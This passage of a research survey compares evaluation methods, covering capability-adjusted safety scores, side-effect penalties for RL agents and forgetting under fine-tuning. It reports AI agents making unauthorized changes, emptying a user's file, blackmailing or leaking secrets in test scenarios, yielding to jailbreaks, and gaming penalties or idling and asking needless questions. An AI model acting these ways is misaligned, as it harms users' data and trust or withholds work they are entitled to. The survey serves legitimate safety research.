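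This calculation treats an excess at 57% accuracy as equivalent to one at 74%, but a method's excess can grow or shrink as accuracy rises. The slope also comes from comparing different models, so it may reflect other differences between them, such as the amount of training data.

This approach is best developed in research on image recognition. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models that classify photographs from the ImageNet dataset, to see how well they classified new photographs that differed from those in the standard test.

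One model might score 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new photographs, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the new photographs, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues want to call the first model more robust. They call standard accuracy a confounder, although in the causal terms used earlier it is a mediator whenever the training method changes it.

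They plotted accuracy on the new photographs against standard accuracy for 78 ordinary models, after transforming both scales with the *logit*, $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where models have less room to move, and makes the trend close to a straight line. The predicted accuracy on the new photographs for a model with standard accuracy $x$ is

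$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big),$$

where $\operatorname{expit}$ reverses the logit and $w$ and $b$ come from a linear regression on the ordinary models. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is standard accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new photographs. If $w$ were 1 and $b$ were −0.6, the trend would predict 68.7% for the first model and 83.2% for the second. Their effective robustness would be +6.3 and −7.2 points.

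The trend fitted very well on ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers had collected to reproduce the original one, with standard accuracy explaining almost all the variation between ordinary models. Most techniques meant to improve robustness to such natural changes did little beyond improving standard accuracy. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, and even three of the best of these gained only 1.1 to 2.1 points.

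### Why effective robustness is not enough

A training method can raise effective robustness by making a model worse at everything. If standard accuracy falls by 20 points and accuracy on the new photographs falls by only 10, the model may land above the trend, but nobody would want it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*,

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f),$$

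where $f'$ is the model with the robustness technique and $f$ is the same model without it. This is a raw comparison, and it estimates the total effect of the technique. Substituting the definition of $\rho$ shows how the two are related:

$$\tau(f')=\big[\rho(f')-\rho(f)\big]+\big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f'))-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in effective robustness, and the second is the change that the trend predicts from the new standard accuracy.

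Effective robustness and relative robustness gave opposite results for models trained on deliberately distorted images. Taori and colleagues tested these models on video, scoring each on the frame it handled worst among near-identical neighbors. On one video dataset, the models' effective robustness averaged +6.7 points. But among models built on the ResNet50 network, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so the ordinary versions did better even on the hardest frames. Taori and colleagues consider a technique useful only if both measures are positive.

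The same two figures would be useful for drift, with the signs reversed because less drift is better. A new method might cause less drift than expected for its accuracy but still more than the system it replaces.

### The verdict depends on what counts as performance

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that the choice of standard test can reverse the result (*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*). They compared how well models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, classified the photographs in ImageNetV2.

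The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the measure of performance, and the ImageNet models did when the measure was accuracy on YFCC pictures. A model does badly on a test that doesn't match its training data, so the trend predicts a low score on the new photographs, and an ordinary score then makes the model look robust.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use both tests and fit a plane instead of a line:

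$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the accuracies on the two tests. They also tried this on 148 models trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 (a set of small images) or on both. On a newer test set called CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points when CIFAR-10 accuracy was the only measure of performance. It fell to 0.56 points with both measures.

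If an added performance measure partly measures the side effect, though, adjusting for it removes some of the difference researchers want to find. Accuracy on users who have already drifted is one such measure. Researchers have to decide what counts as performance before they fit the trend, because they can't determine this from how well the trend fits.

### Safety scores adjusted for general capability

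A newer language model may score better on a safety test only because it is better at most tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each model a capability score, using the single weighted combination of ordinary capability benchmarks that best separated the models, and correlated this score with safety benchmarks. Among chat models, capability had a correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers often use to measure alignment with human preferences. This was higher than the average correlation between ordinary capability benchmarks, which was about 0.68.

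Other measures give different results. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether a model's beliefs are true separately from whether it states what it believes, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering behavior such as deception and manipulation. For the 19 models with a capability score from the research group Epoch AI, a general alignment factor correlated at 0.72 with capability. This leaves nearly half the variation in the alignment factor unexplained, though some of that variation must be noise.

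These studies measured how closely safety follows capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, went further and used the residuals, as effective robustness does. They ranked models by capability, using the average score on two tests of knowledge and science, and by several measures of safety. They then took each model's actual safety rank and subtracted the safety rank predicted by its capability rank.

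Large differences in safety remained among models with similar capability. On a measure of how often models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. After the adjustment, the company that made a model still predicted its safety fairly well. On a scale where 1 would mean that the company explained all the variation, the effect size was 0.34 for blackmail and leaking and 0.57 for resisting *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Companies differ in their data and policies as well as their training methods, so these figures do not show that training methods caused the differences.

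Across 19 models, AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, had a correlation of 0.72 with the jailbreak test after the adjustment, so the adjusted scores were not just noise. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation doesn't establish a general trait of safety.

A single score may not capture safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and needed three factors to describe them. One factor had tests of refusing harmful requests at one end and a test of not refusing harmless ones at the other, so averaging the two would hide the trade-off. Capability is closer to a single quantity. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a smaller second dimension,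 on which models good at agentic tasks tend to be worse at vision and mathematics. An adjustment for capability based on knowledge tests may therefore be wrong for agents.

### Planning well and planning safely

Another approach is to measure the ability to act and the tendency to act safely separately. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this for robots in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. One of their tasks is to put down a knife when a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table and putting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but only the second is safe. The models had to work out the danger themselves.

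Across 23 models, the share of tasks completed safely was very close to the product of the share completed at all and a separate measure of how often the model avoided danger. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the completion rate by 26.8 percentage points and danger avoidance by only 4.5. The larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

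Two models in the study had nearly equal completion rates without any adjustment. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 99.5% of the tasks, and a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 99.3%. Of the plans that worked, 81.4% of GPT-5's were safe, compared with 56.7% of DeepSeek's. The difference in planning ability is too small to explain this gap.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, made a similar separation for agents that operate phones. They collected 700 moments at which the next tap could be unsafe, such as a page asking for payment, and recorded whether each agent acted safely, acted unsafely or did nothing useful. One agent, AutoGLM, avoided harm in 90.5% of cases but acted safely in only 19.0%. In the rest of the harmless cases, it did nothing useful.

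Across the eight agents, the rate of taking any relevant action correlated at 0.91 with general skill at using a phone, while the share of relevant actions that were safe correlated at only 0.24. That share is a fairer measure than harmlessness, but it counts only the cases in which the agent took a relevant action. A weak agent may manage to act only on simple screens, where the safe choice may also be easier. Comparing two agents only at moments when both acted would ensure that they faced the same screens, but it could still leave out the harder ones.

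### Does the trend hold for other models?

Subtracting a trend works only if the trend applies to the models being compared. Taori and colleagues found that this failed on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet50 network misclassified them. Models weaker than ResNet50 scored close to chance, while scores rose steeply among stronger models. A line fitted to the weaker models would predict almost no improvement, so every stronger model would appear remarkably robust.

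The trend can also change as new models appear. In the first 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested for blackmail and leaking, the rank correlation between capability and safety was −0.44, so more capable models tended to be less safe. In the 19 models they added later, it was +0.07. The most capable of 21 models is ten ranks above the middle in capability. If its safety is average, it is 4.4 ranks safer than a slope of −0.44 predicts, but 0.7 ranks less safe than a slope of +0.07 predicts. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, since the interval for the change from the original set to the combined set included zero.

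A single line through several groups of models may also describe none of them. More capable models tended to be safer on the same measure among OpenAI's eight models (a correlation of +0.59), but less safe among the five Qwen models (−0.90). Correlations from so few models are unreliable. In the same study, a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks among seven models disappeared when 18 models were included.

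Some trends do hold for later models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores that models could reach with a given amount of computing. They fitted the relationship to earlier models and tested it on later ones. Errors were below 2% on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the best scores kept rising past the predicted limit. The study predicted capability, so it is only indirect evidence that trends in side effects would last.

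Researchers can run the same test on a trend in drift. They leave out all the recommenders of one type, or all the newest ones, fit the trend to the rest, and measure how far off its predictions are for the ones they left out. They should also leave the methods being compared out of the fit, because including them shifts the trend towards their results and makes their excess drift look smaller. If predictions for ordinary recommenders are typically off by 0.05, an unexplained difference of 0.056 between methods E and F is weak evidence that F causes more drift than E after accounting for accuracy.

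## Do penalties on changing the environment reduce side effects for the same reward?

Penalties reduce side effects at equal reward in some simulated worlds. On three of the four tasks in the best-known experiment, agents trained with a penalty earned at least about as much reward as agents trained without one and caused 25% to 72% fewer side effects. On the fourth task, they caused fewer side effects but earned less reward. Other penalties made agents idle or led them to prevent changes that would have happened in the agents' absence.

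### Reward minus a penalty

An impact measure is a number for how much an agent has changed its environment. Engineers subtract it from the reward during training, so that at each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation between the two and $\lambda$ is a weight. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs does not outweigh the reward for making an omelette. The examples come from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, who point out that designers can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and that each choice can go wrong.

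One simple deviation measure asks whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. But a single irreversible action brings this penalty to its maximum, so after breaking one vase the agent loses nothing by breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d(c;b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\max\big(0,\;R(b;x)-R(c;x)\big).$$

Here $c$ is the current state, $b$ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all $N$ possible states $x$. In the simplest version, $R(c;x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $c$ to $x$ and 0 if it cannot. Suppose a room holds two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four states. With both intact, all four states are reachable. If the agent breaks one vase, two states remain reachable and the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, one state remains reachable and the penalty is 0.75.

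*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task, and penalizes each action for changing how well the agent could do on them:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then did its best, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. If there is only one auxiliary goal, pushing a box into a corner lowers its $Q_i$ from 5 to 3, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, then the penalty for the push is 0.2. Unlike the relative reachability formula above, this one also penalizes gains in ability.

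The future-task approach, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, pays the agent a bonus for staying able to do whatever someone might ask next. Let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps needed to reach the goal of future task $i$ from state $s$. In a world without chance events, the bonus is

$$r_{aux}=\lambda D\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))},$$

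where $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, $\gamma$ is a discount just below 1, and $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. Say $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the future task is to put flowers in a vase. If the vase is three steps away in the baseline and five steps away for the agent, the task contributes $0.9^5$, or 0.59, out of a possible 0.73. If the agent has broken the vase, the task contributes nothing. It also contributes nothing if the vase would have broken anyway, so the agent gains nothing by rescuing it. In such a world the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

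### Sushi on a conveyor belt

A small gridworld shows why the baseline matters. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. The task reward is the same either way, so any difference in behavior comes from the penalty.

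With the *starting state* as the baseline, the agent loses points when the person eats the sushi, because it can no longer reach any state that includes the sushi. It can avoid the loss by removing the dish before the person eats. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with 20 random seeds and found that the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both led to this interference. These agents scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while agents with no penalty scored 0.8.

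The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere, and agents with either penalty scored close to 1.

The inaction baseline caused a problem in a second gridworld, where the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under several penalties, the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that step only, removed this behavior.

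However, a stepwise baseline can miss harm that comes later. If an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and leaving it open will let the wind knock over a vase, the agent receives the penalty when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the open door, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. The 2020 paper therefore went back to measuring from the start of the episode.

That paper also compared agents at nearly equal task reward. For each bonus, the researchers used the largest weight that still let the agent earn full task reward, or at least 90% of it for agents that estimated the bonus with a neural network. The table gives the average number of incidents per episode.

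| Bonus | Sushi removed | Vase broken | Box stuck in a corner | Boxes stuck in a two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

So in these worlds the future-task bonus removed side effects without reducing reward. The agent took more time, though, because the safe routes around the vase and the box are longer. The exact version also ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. On that puzzle, the estimated version reduced the number of stuck boxes from 3 to about 1.

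### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* offered a larger test, set on a grid of cells that follow Conway's Game of Life. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The agent can walk and create or destroy the cells next to it. It earns three points for each live cell on a marked square in creation tasks and one point for each red cell it destroys in removal tasks. Navigation tasks only require it to reach an exit. Some levels have spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

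Fragile green patterns lie among the targets but don't affect the reward. An agent can disrupt a pattern just by walking past, because the cells around the agent temporarily stop changing.

To score side effects, the software runs the world for 1,000 more steps after the agent finishes and records how often each square holds a green cell. It does the same for a copy of the world in which the agent never acted. The score is the *earth mover's distance* between the two patterns, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell $x$ squares counts as $\tanh(x/5)$, which is 0.20 for one square and 0.96 for ten. Adding or deleting a cell counts as 1.

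Agents trained without a penalty reduced their side effects by 30–50% early in training, as they learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, their performance kept improving without a further drop in side effects.

Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each cell of any color that differed from its starting state. They kept this penalty different from the test score because an agent trained on the score would learn to protect only green cells. Each table entry gives performance as a share of the maximum, followed by side effects on green cells.

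| Task | No penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, still world | 0.48, 0.35 | 0.48, 0.33 | 0.42, 0.21 | 0.26, 0.13 |
| Removal, still world | 0.76, 0.27 | 0.70, 0.21 | 0.70, 0.19 | 0.49, 0.12 |
| Creation, with spawners | 0.48, 0.27 | 0.39, 0.22 | 0.29, 0.23 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Removal, with spawners | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.70, 0.23 | 0.29, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Only one penalized agent matched the performance of its unpenalized counterpart, and its side effects were 0.02 lower. Each figure comes from a single trained agent, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

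On the first task, a penalty of 1.0 reduced side effects by 40% and performance by an eighth, to 0.42. No unpenalized agent with the same performance was available for comparison, but an early checkpoint from unpenalized training would provide one. Side effects fell early in training and then leveled off, so that checkpoint would probably have had at least as many side effects as the fully trained unpenalized agent. This suggests that the penalty did reduce side effects at equal performance. However, the training curves come from other levels, and an unpenalized agent whose performance was lowered in another way, such as by leaving each level early, might have had fewer side effects.

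On tasks with spawners, the penalty largely failed, and the largest penalty stopped agents from doing much at all. The sushi problem also recurred. The penalty measured deviation from the starting state, so every new yellow cell counted as a deviation, and agents destroyed the yellow patterns. On the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised side effects on yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91, while those on green cells fell slightly. Results were even worse on the navigation task, where a penalty of 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects on green cells.

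### Attainable utility, task by task

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the attainable utility preservation penalty in SafeLife. It compared agents trained with the penalty to agents trained on the task reward alone. Both used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so the penalty was the main difference.

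SafeLife has billions of states, far too many for the exact methods used in gridworlds. The researchers therefore used a single auxiliary goal with no designed meaning. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to raise the number, then trained on the task with the penalty for the rest of its steps. Both kinds of agent had the same total number of steps.

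| Task | Reward, compared with PPO | Side effects, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, easy still world | Higher | 27.8% |
| Removal, easy still world | About equal | About 75% |
| Creation, harder still world | Lower | 63% |
| Creation, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

Reward was about equal only on the removal task, so the side effects in that row can be compared directly. They fell by about a quarter.

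On the easy creation task and the task with spawners, the penalized agents earned more reward than PPO and caused fewer side effects. If their reward were lowered to match PPO's, they would cause more side effects than PPO only if the change more than tripled their side effects on the first task or more than doubled them on the second. The results give no reason to expect this.

The 27.8% figure is less certain. Turner and colleagues report that, in a separate sweep of settings on the same task, the default settings achieved 98% of PPO's reward with just over half of its side effects. They note that results depended on which levels the software generated. The sweep is closer to a matched comparison, so about half of PPO's side effects is the better estimate for this task.

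On the harder creation task, the penalized agents caused 63% of PPO's side effects but earned less reward, by an amount the paper plots but doesn't state. They also took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO. If side effects grew in proportion to the work done, an agent that did 63% of the work would cause 63% of the side effects even without a penalty. Readers can roughly check this on the published curves by finding the point in training where PPO earned the penalized agents' final reward and looking up its side effects there, but that compares a partly trained agent with a fully trained one. A sweep of $\lambda$ on this task would be a better test, but the researchers swept it only on the easy task, where raising the maximum from 0.1 to 0.5 made agents more cautious and larger values made them stop moving.

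The researchers also tested a penalty on any change from the starting state. In the three still worlds, agents trained with it caused about as many side effects as those trained with the attainable utility penalty, or fewer, and clearly fewer on two tasks, but they always earned less reward. Neither penalty was better on both measures in these worlds, and without full curves of side effects against reward, we can't tell which causes fewer side effects at equal reward. With spawners, agents trained with the simpler penalty usually earned no reward.

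The higher reward with the penalty was contrary to Wainwright and Eckersley's expectation that safety would always reduce performance. A penalty cannot raise the reward of an agent that already earns the maximum, but PPO had not reached that point. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning. If so, some of the advantage in reward might disappear with longer training. Turner and colleagues also tested agents on the levels used in training, so their results are only weak evidence about unfamiliar levels.

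### A second agent as the penalty

Miret and colleagues built the penalty from a second, "safe" agent, trained only to avoid side effects. The penalty in the main agent's training objective was $\beta$ times the distance between the two agents' action probabilities. This distance is large if, for example, the safe agent would almost certainly stand still and the main agent would almost certainly destroy a cell. Without further training, a safe agent trained on one SafeLife task could also guide a main agent on another.

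The researchers compared this method with subtracting a side-effect penalty from the reward. On creation tasks in still worlds, the two methods had similar performance and similar side effects, so this nearly matched comparison showed no advantage for either. On removal tasks in still worlds, the subtracted penalty gave slightly lower performance and slightly fewer side effects, so it is unclear which method is better. On removal tasks in changing worlds, the subtracted penalty produced the idle agent described earlier, so comparing side effects there is not meaningful.

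These results are harder to interpret because the researchers chose one setting per method by their own judgment and picked each run's best checkpoint using the same 100 levels on which they reported results. They acknowledged that the outcome depended strongly on the settings and called for Pareto frontiers to show the whole trade-off.

### Benchmarks for language-model agents

These experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and the SafeLife agents were small networks that learned one game from scratch. The experiments' percentages are now of historical interest because current agents are language models that run commands and send email. Several benchmarks from 2026 score these newer agents on side effects as well as task success. *ClashBench* (2026), which tests whether agents disrupt a task already in progress, cites the earlier work on impact as a forerunner.

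*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 150 ordinary tasks, each with one automatic test for success and another for a particular kind of harm. In one task, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another without adding the text again if it is run twice. An agent can do this by emptying the second file, which destroys the user's data.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with harm | Harm among completed tasks |
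|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 60% |

The two Claude models completed nearly the same number of tasks, but their harm rates differ by 16 points, with standard errors of about 4 points each. GPT-5.5 Pro looks slightly safer than Claude Opus 5 in the third column and slightly less safe in the last, because it failed more tasks. Both gaps are within the margin of error.

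None of these rates describes everyday use, because the researchers reworded each task until a weaker agent completed it and caused the harm, then kept the 150 best examples. People checked 25 of these and judged 21 valid.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and counted every change the user had not authorized, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer's email. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal at similar rates (87.6% and 88.1% of tasks), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of tasks, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

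The published rates imply that this match also holds on the 156 clear tasks. DeepSeek met the goal in 131 of them, with unauthorized changes in 20, and GPT-5.4 met it in 132, with unauthorized changes in 3. The overall match alone could be misleading, because 45 of the tasks are ambiguous requests that automatically count as successes. The right response to these requests is to ask a question, and any change counts as a violation.

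Some agents avoid harm by hesitating. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorized changes, at 5.5%, but it asked needless questions most often, in 17.3% of clear tasks. *SEAM* (2026) addresses this for agents that operate computers by pairing each task that would be harmful in context with a harmless counterpart. An agent that completes neither task may be incapable rather than careful.

The office benchmark also tested two instructions meant to reduce side effects. Telling models to ask for confirmation before risky changes cut unauthorized changes by 52–71% but lowered the goal rate by 13 to 17 points. The goal rate includes automatic successes, which could not fall, so the drop on the other tasks was larger. For GPT-5.4, the figures imply that successes fell from 65 to 46 of the 70 clear tasks in this experiment. Telling models to list their planned changes first lowered the goal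 rate less. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, it reduced unauthorized changes from 24.3% to 13.0%, and the goal rate fell by only 1.7 points. For the other two models tested, the reduction in unauthorized changes was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, compared training methods rather than finished models and prompts. They gave small language models tools labeled by effect, such as reading, writing or destroying data, and checked automatically whether a model obtained confirmation before each irreversible action. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples raised the task success of one model, Qwen3-4B, from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task. Starting from the fine-tuned model, they tried three ways of training against bad actions, including negative preference optimization, which was discussed earlier as an unlearning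 method. None did better than more fine-tuning on good examples in any test with unfamiliar tasks or tools.

Models that saw the good examples but never the effect labels learned to ask for confirmation with particular tools, and often failed to ask when given new tools in an online shop. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

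## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning for the same gain?

In the best-known comparison, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning that scored the same on the new task. A later study found, in different experiments, that lowering the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning removed most of the forgetting and kept nearly the same gain. It did not repeat the original comparison, so reinforcement learning may still cause less forgetting in that setting.

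### The frontiers in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing the right software command for a request). They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task, they trained one group of models by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, which used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six older benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and programming, and checked whether the robot could still open and close drawers.

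They then compared the two methods' Pareto frontiers. For supervised fine-tuning of the language models, they varied the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ and the batch size (the number of examples per learning step) from 16 to 128. They kept only the runs within two accuracy points of the frontier and fitted a curve through them.

As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the older benchmarks fell with supervised fine-tuning but hardly changed with reinforcement learning. The fall was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with supervised fine-tuning kept some older abilities at moderate accuracy but lost them quickly at high accuracy.

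The listed settings allow 80 combinations for supervised fine-tuning and only 10 for reinforcement learning. A method with more runs tends to get a better frontier, so this imbalance should have helped supervised fine-tuning and cannot explain why it did worse.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose a law of forgetting. A model forgets more the further its answers on the new task have moved from its original ones, whichever method trained it. They measure the distance by

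$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x))\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $\pi$ is the model afterwards, and $x$ is a question from the new task $\tau$. Engineers can calculate this without testing any older abilities.

To test the law with little compute, the researchers first trained a small network to recognize items of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The network gave its odd-or-even answer by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Across roughly 500 results per method, a quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$). Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence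 explained 71%.

More aggressive training could raise both KL divergence and forgetting, so these fits do not prove that one causes the other. A further experiment in the toy task is better evidence. The researchers replaced the supervised training labels with the always-correct labels that were closest in KL divergence.

Suppose the network is given an image of an even digit and outputs "0" with probability 0.3, "4" with probability 0.1, and an odd digit otherwise. Dropping the odd digits and rescaling the rest gives the closest correct labels, which are "0" with probability 0.75 and "4" with probability 0.25. Their KL divergence from the network's outputs is 0.92. Labeling every even digit "4" is also always correct, but the divergence is then 2.30.

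In the toy task, supervised training on the closest labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training caused more forgetting when the labels required a larger change than the task did, so the extra forgetting in this task came from the choice of labels rather than from supervised training itself.

Reinforcement learning tends to avoid such changes because it is *on-policy*, meaning it trains on answers the model currently produces. It makes the correct answers more likely, which resembles dropping the wrong ones and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process ends at the always-correct policy closest to the original, under idealized conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

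The researchers also checked whether reinforcement learning benefits from penalizing wrong answers, which supervised fine-tuning does not do. On the chemistry task, an on-policy method that learned only from the model's own correct answers had about the same trade-off between gain and forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that learned from a fixed collection of correct and incorrect answers had about the same trade-off as supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the penalties.

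### A second comparison and a weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions and solve arithmetic puzzles. They used correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, for supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

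Their main comparison used one setting per method, so the gains did not always match. They were close for Qwen2.5-7B on general knowledge, where supervised fine-tuning gained 9.4 points and lost 14.6 on other tasks, while reinforcement learning gained 8.4 and lost 0.2. With Llama-3.1-8B on instruction-following, supervised fine-tuning gained 25.2 points and lost 27.8, while reinforcement learning gained 18.4 and lost 3.4. The Llama results therefore don't show how much supervised fine-tuning would have forgotten if it had stopped at a gain of 18.4 points.

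Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across 18 fine-tuned models. A linear fit with that correlation explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting, though this is not directly comparable with the 71% in *RL's Razor*, which came from a quadratic fit.

Much of the correlation's weakness comes from pooling different tasks. KL divergence reached about 1,250 on the arithmetic puzzles but never exceeded 50 on general knowledge, although models forgot similar amounts. Within each task, the correlations calculated from the published figures are 0.90 for both arithmetic and general knowledge and 0.75 for instruction-following, each based on only six models.

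Even within a task, KL divergence mainly separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers and on correct answers the model itself had produced before training. In four of six pairs, the version with the higher KL divergence forgot less, so an engineer could not have relied on KL divergence to choose between the two sets of answers.

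Training on the model's own initial answers did not prevent forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of every pass through the data largely prevented it. Generating answers once per pass takes less compute than generating them at every step.

In a mathematical simulation, Chen and colleagues compared objectives that correspond to the two methods, at an equal gain of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they represented the model as a single bell curve, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old task under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement objective. With two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, it lost 0.12 under the supervised objective and hardly anything under the reinforcement objective. They consider two curves more realistic for a language model, but which objective forgets less in this simulation depends on whether the model has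 one curve or two.

In the paper's experiments, lowering the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ for supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers reduced forgetting. But the model never reached the same gain, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. The paper concludes that a model has to forget in order to learn well through supervised fine-tuning.

### What a lower learning rate changed

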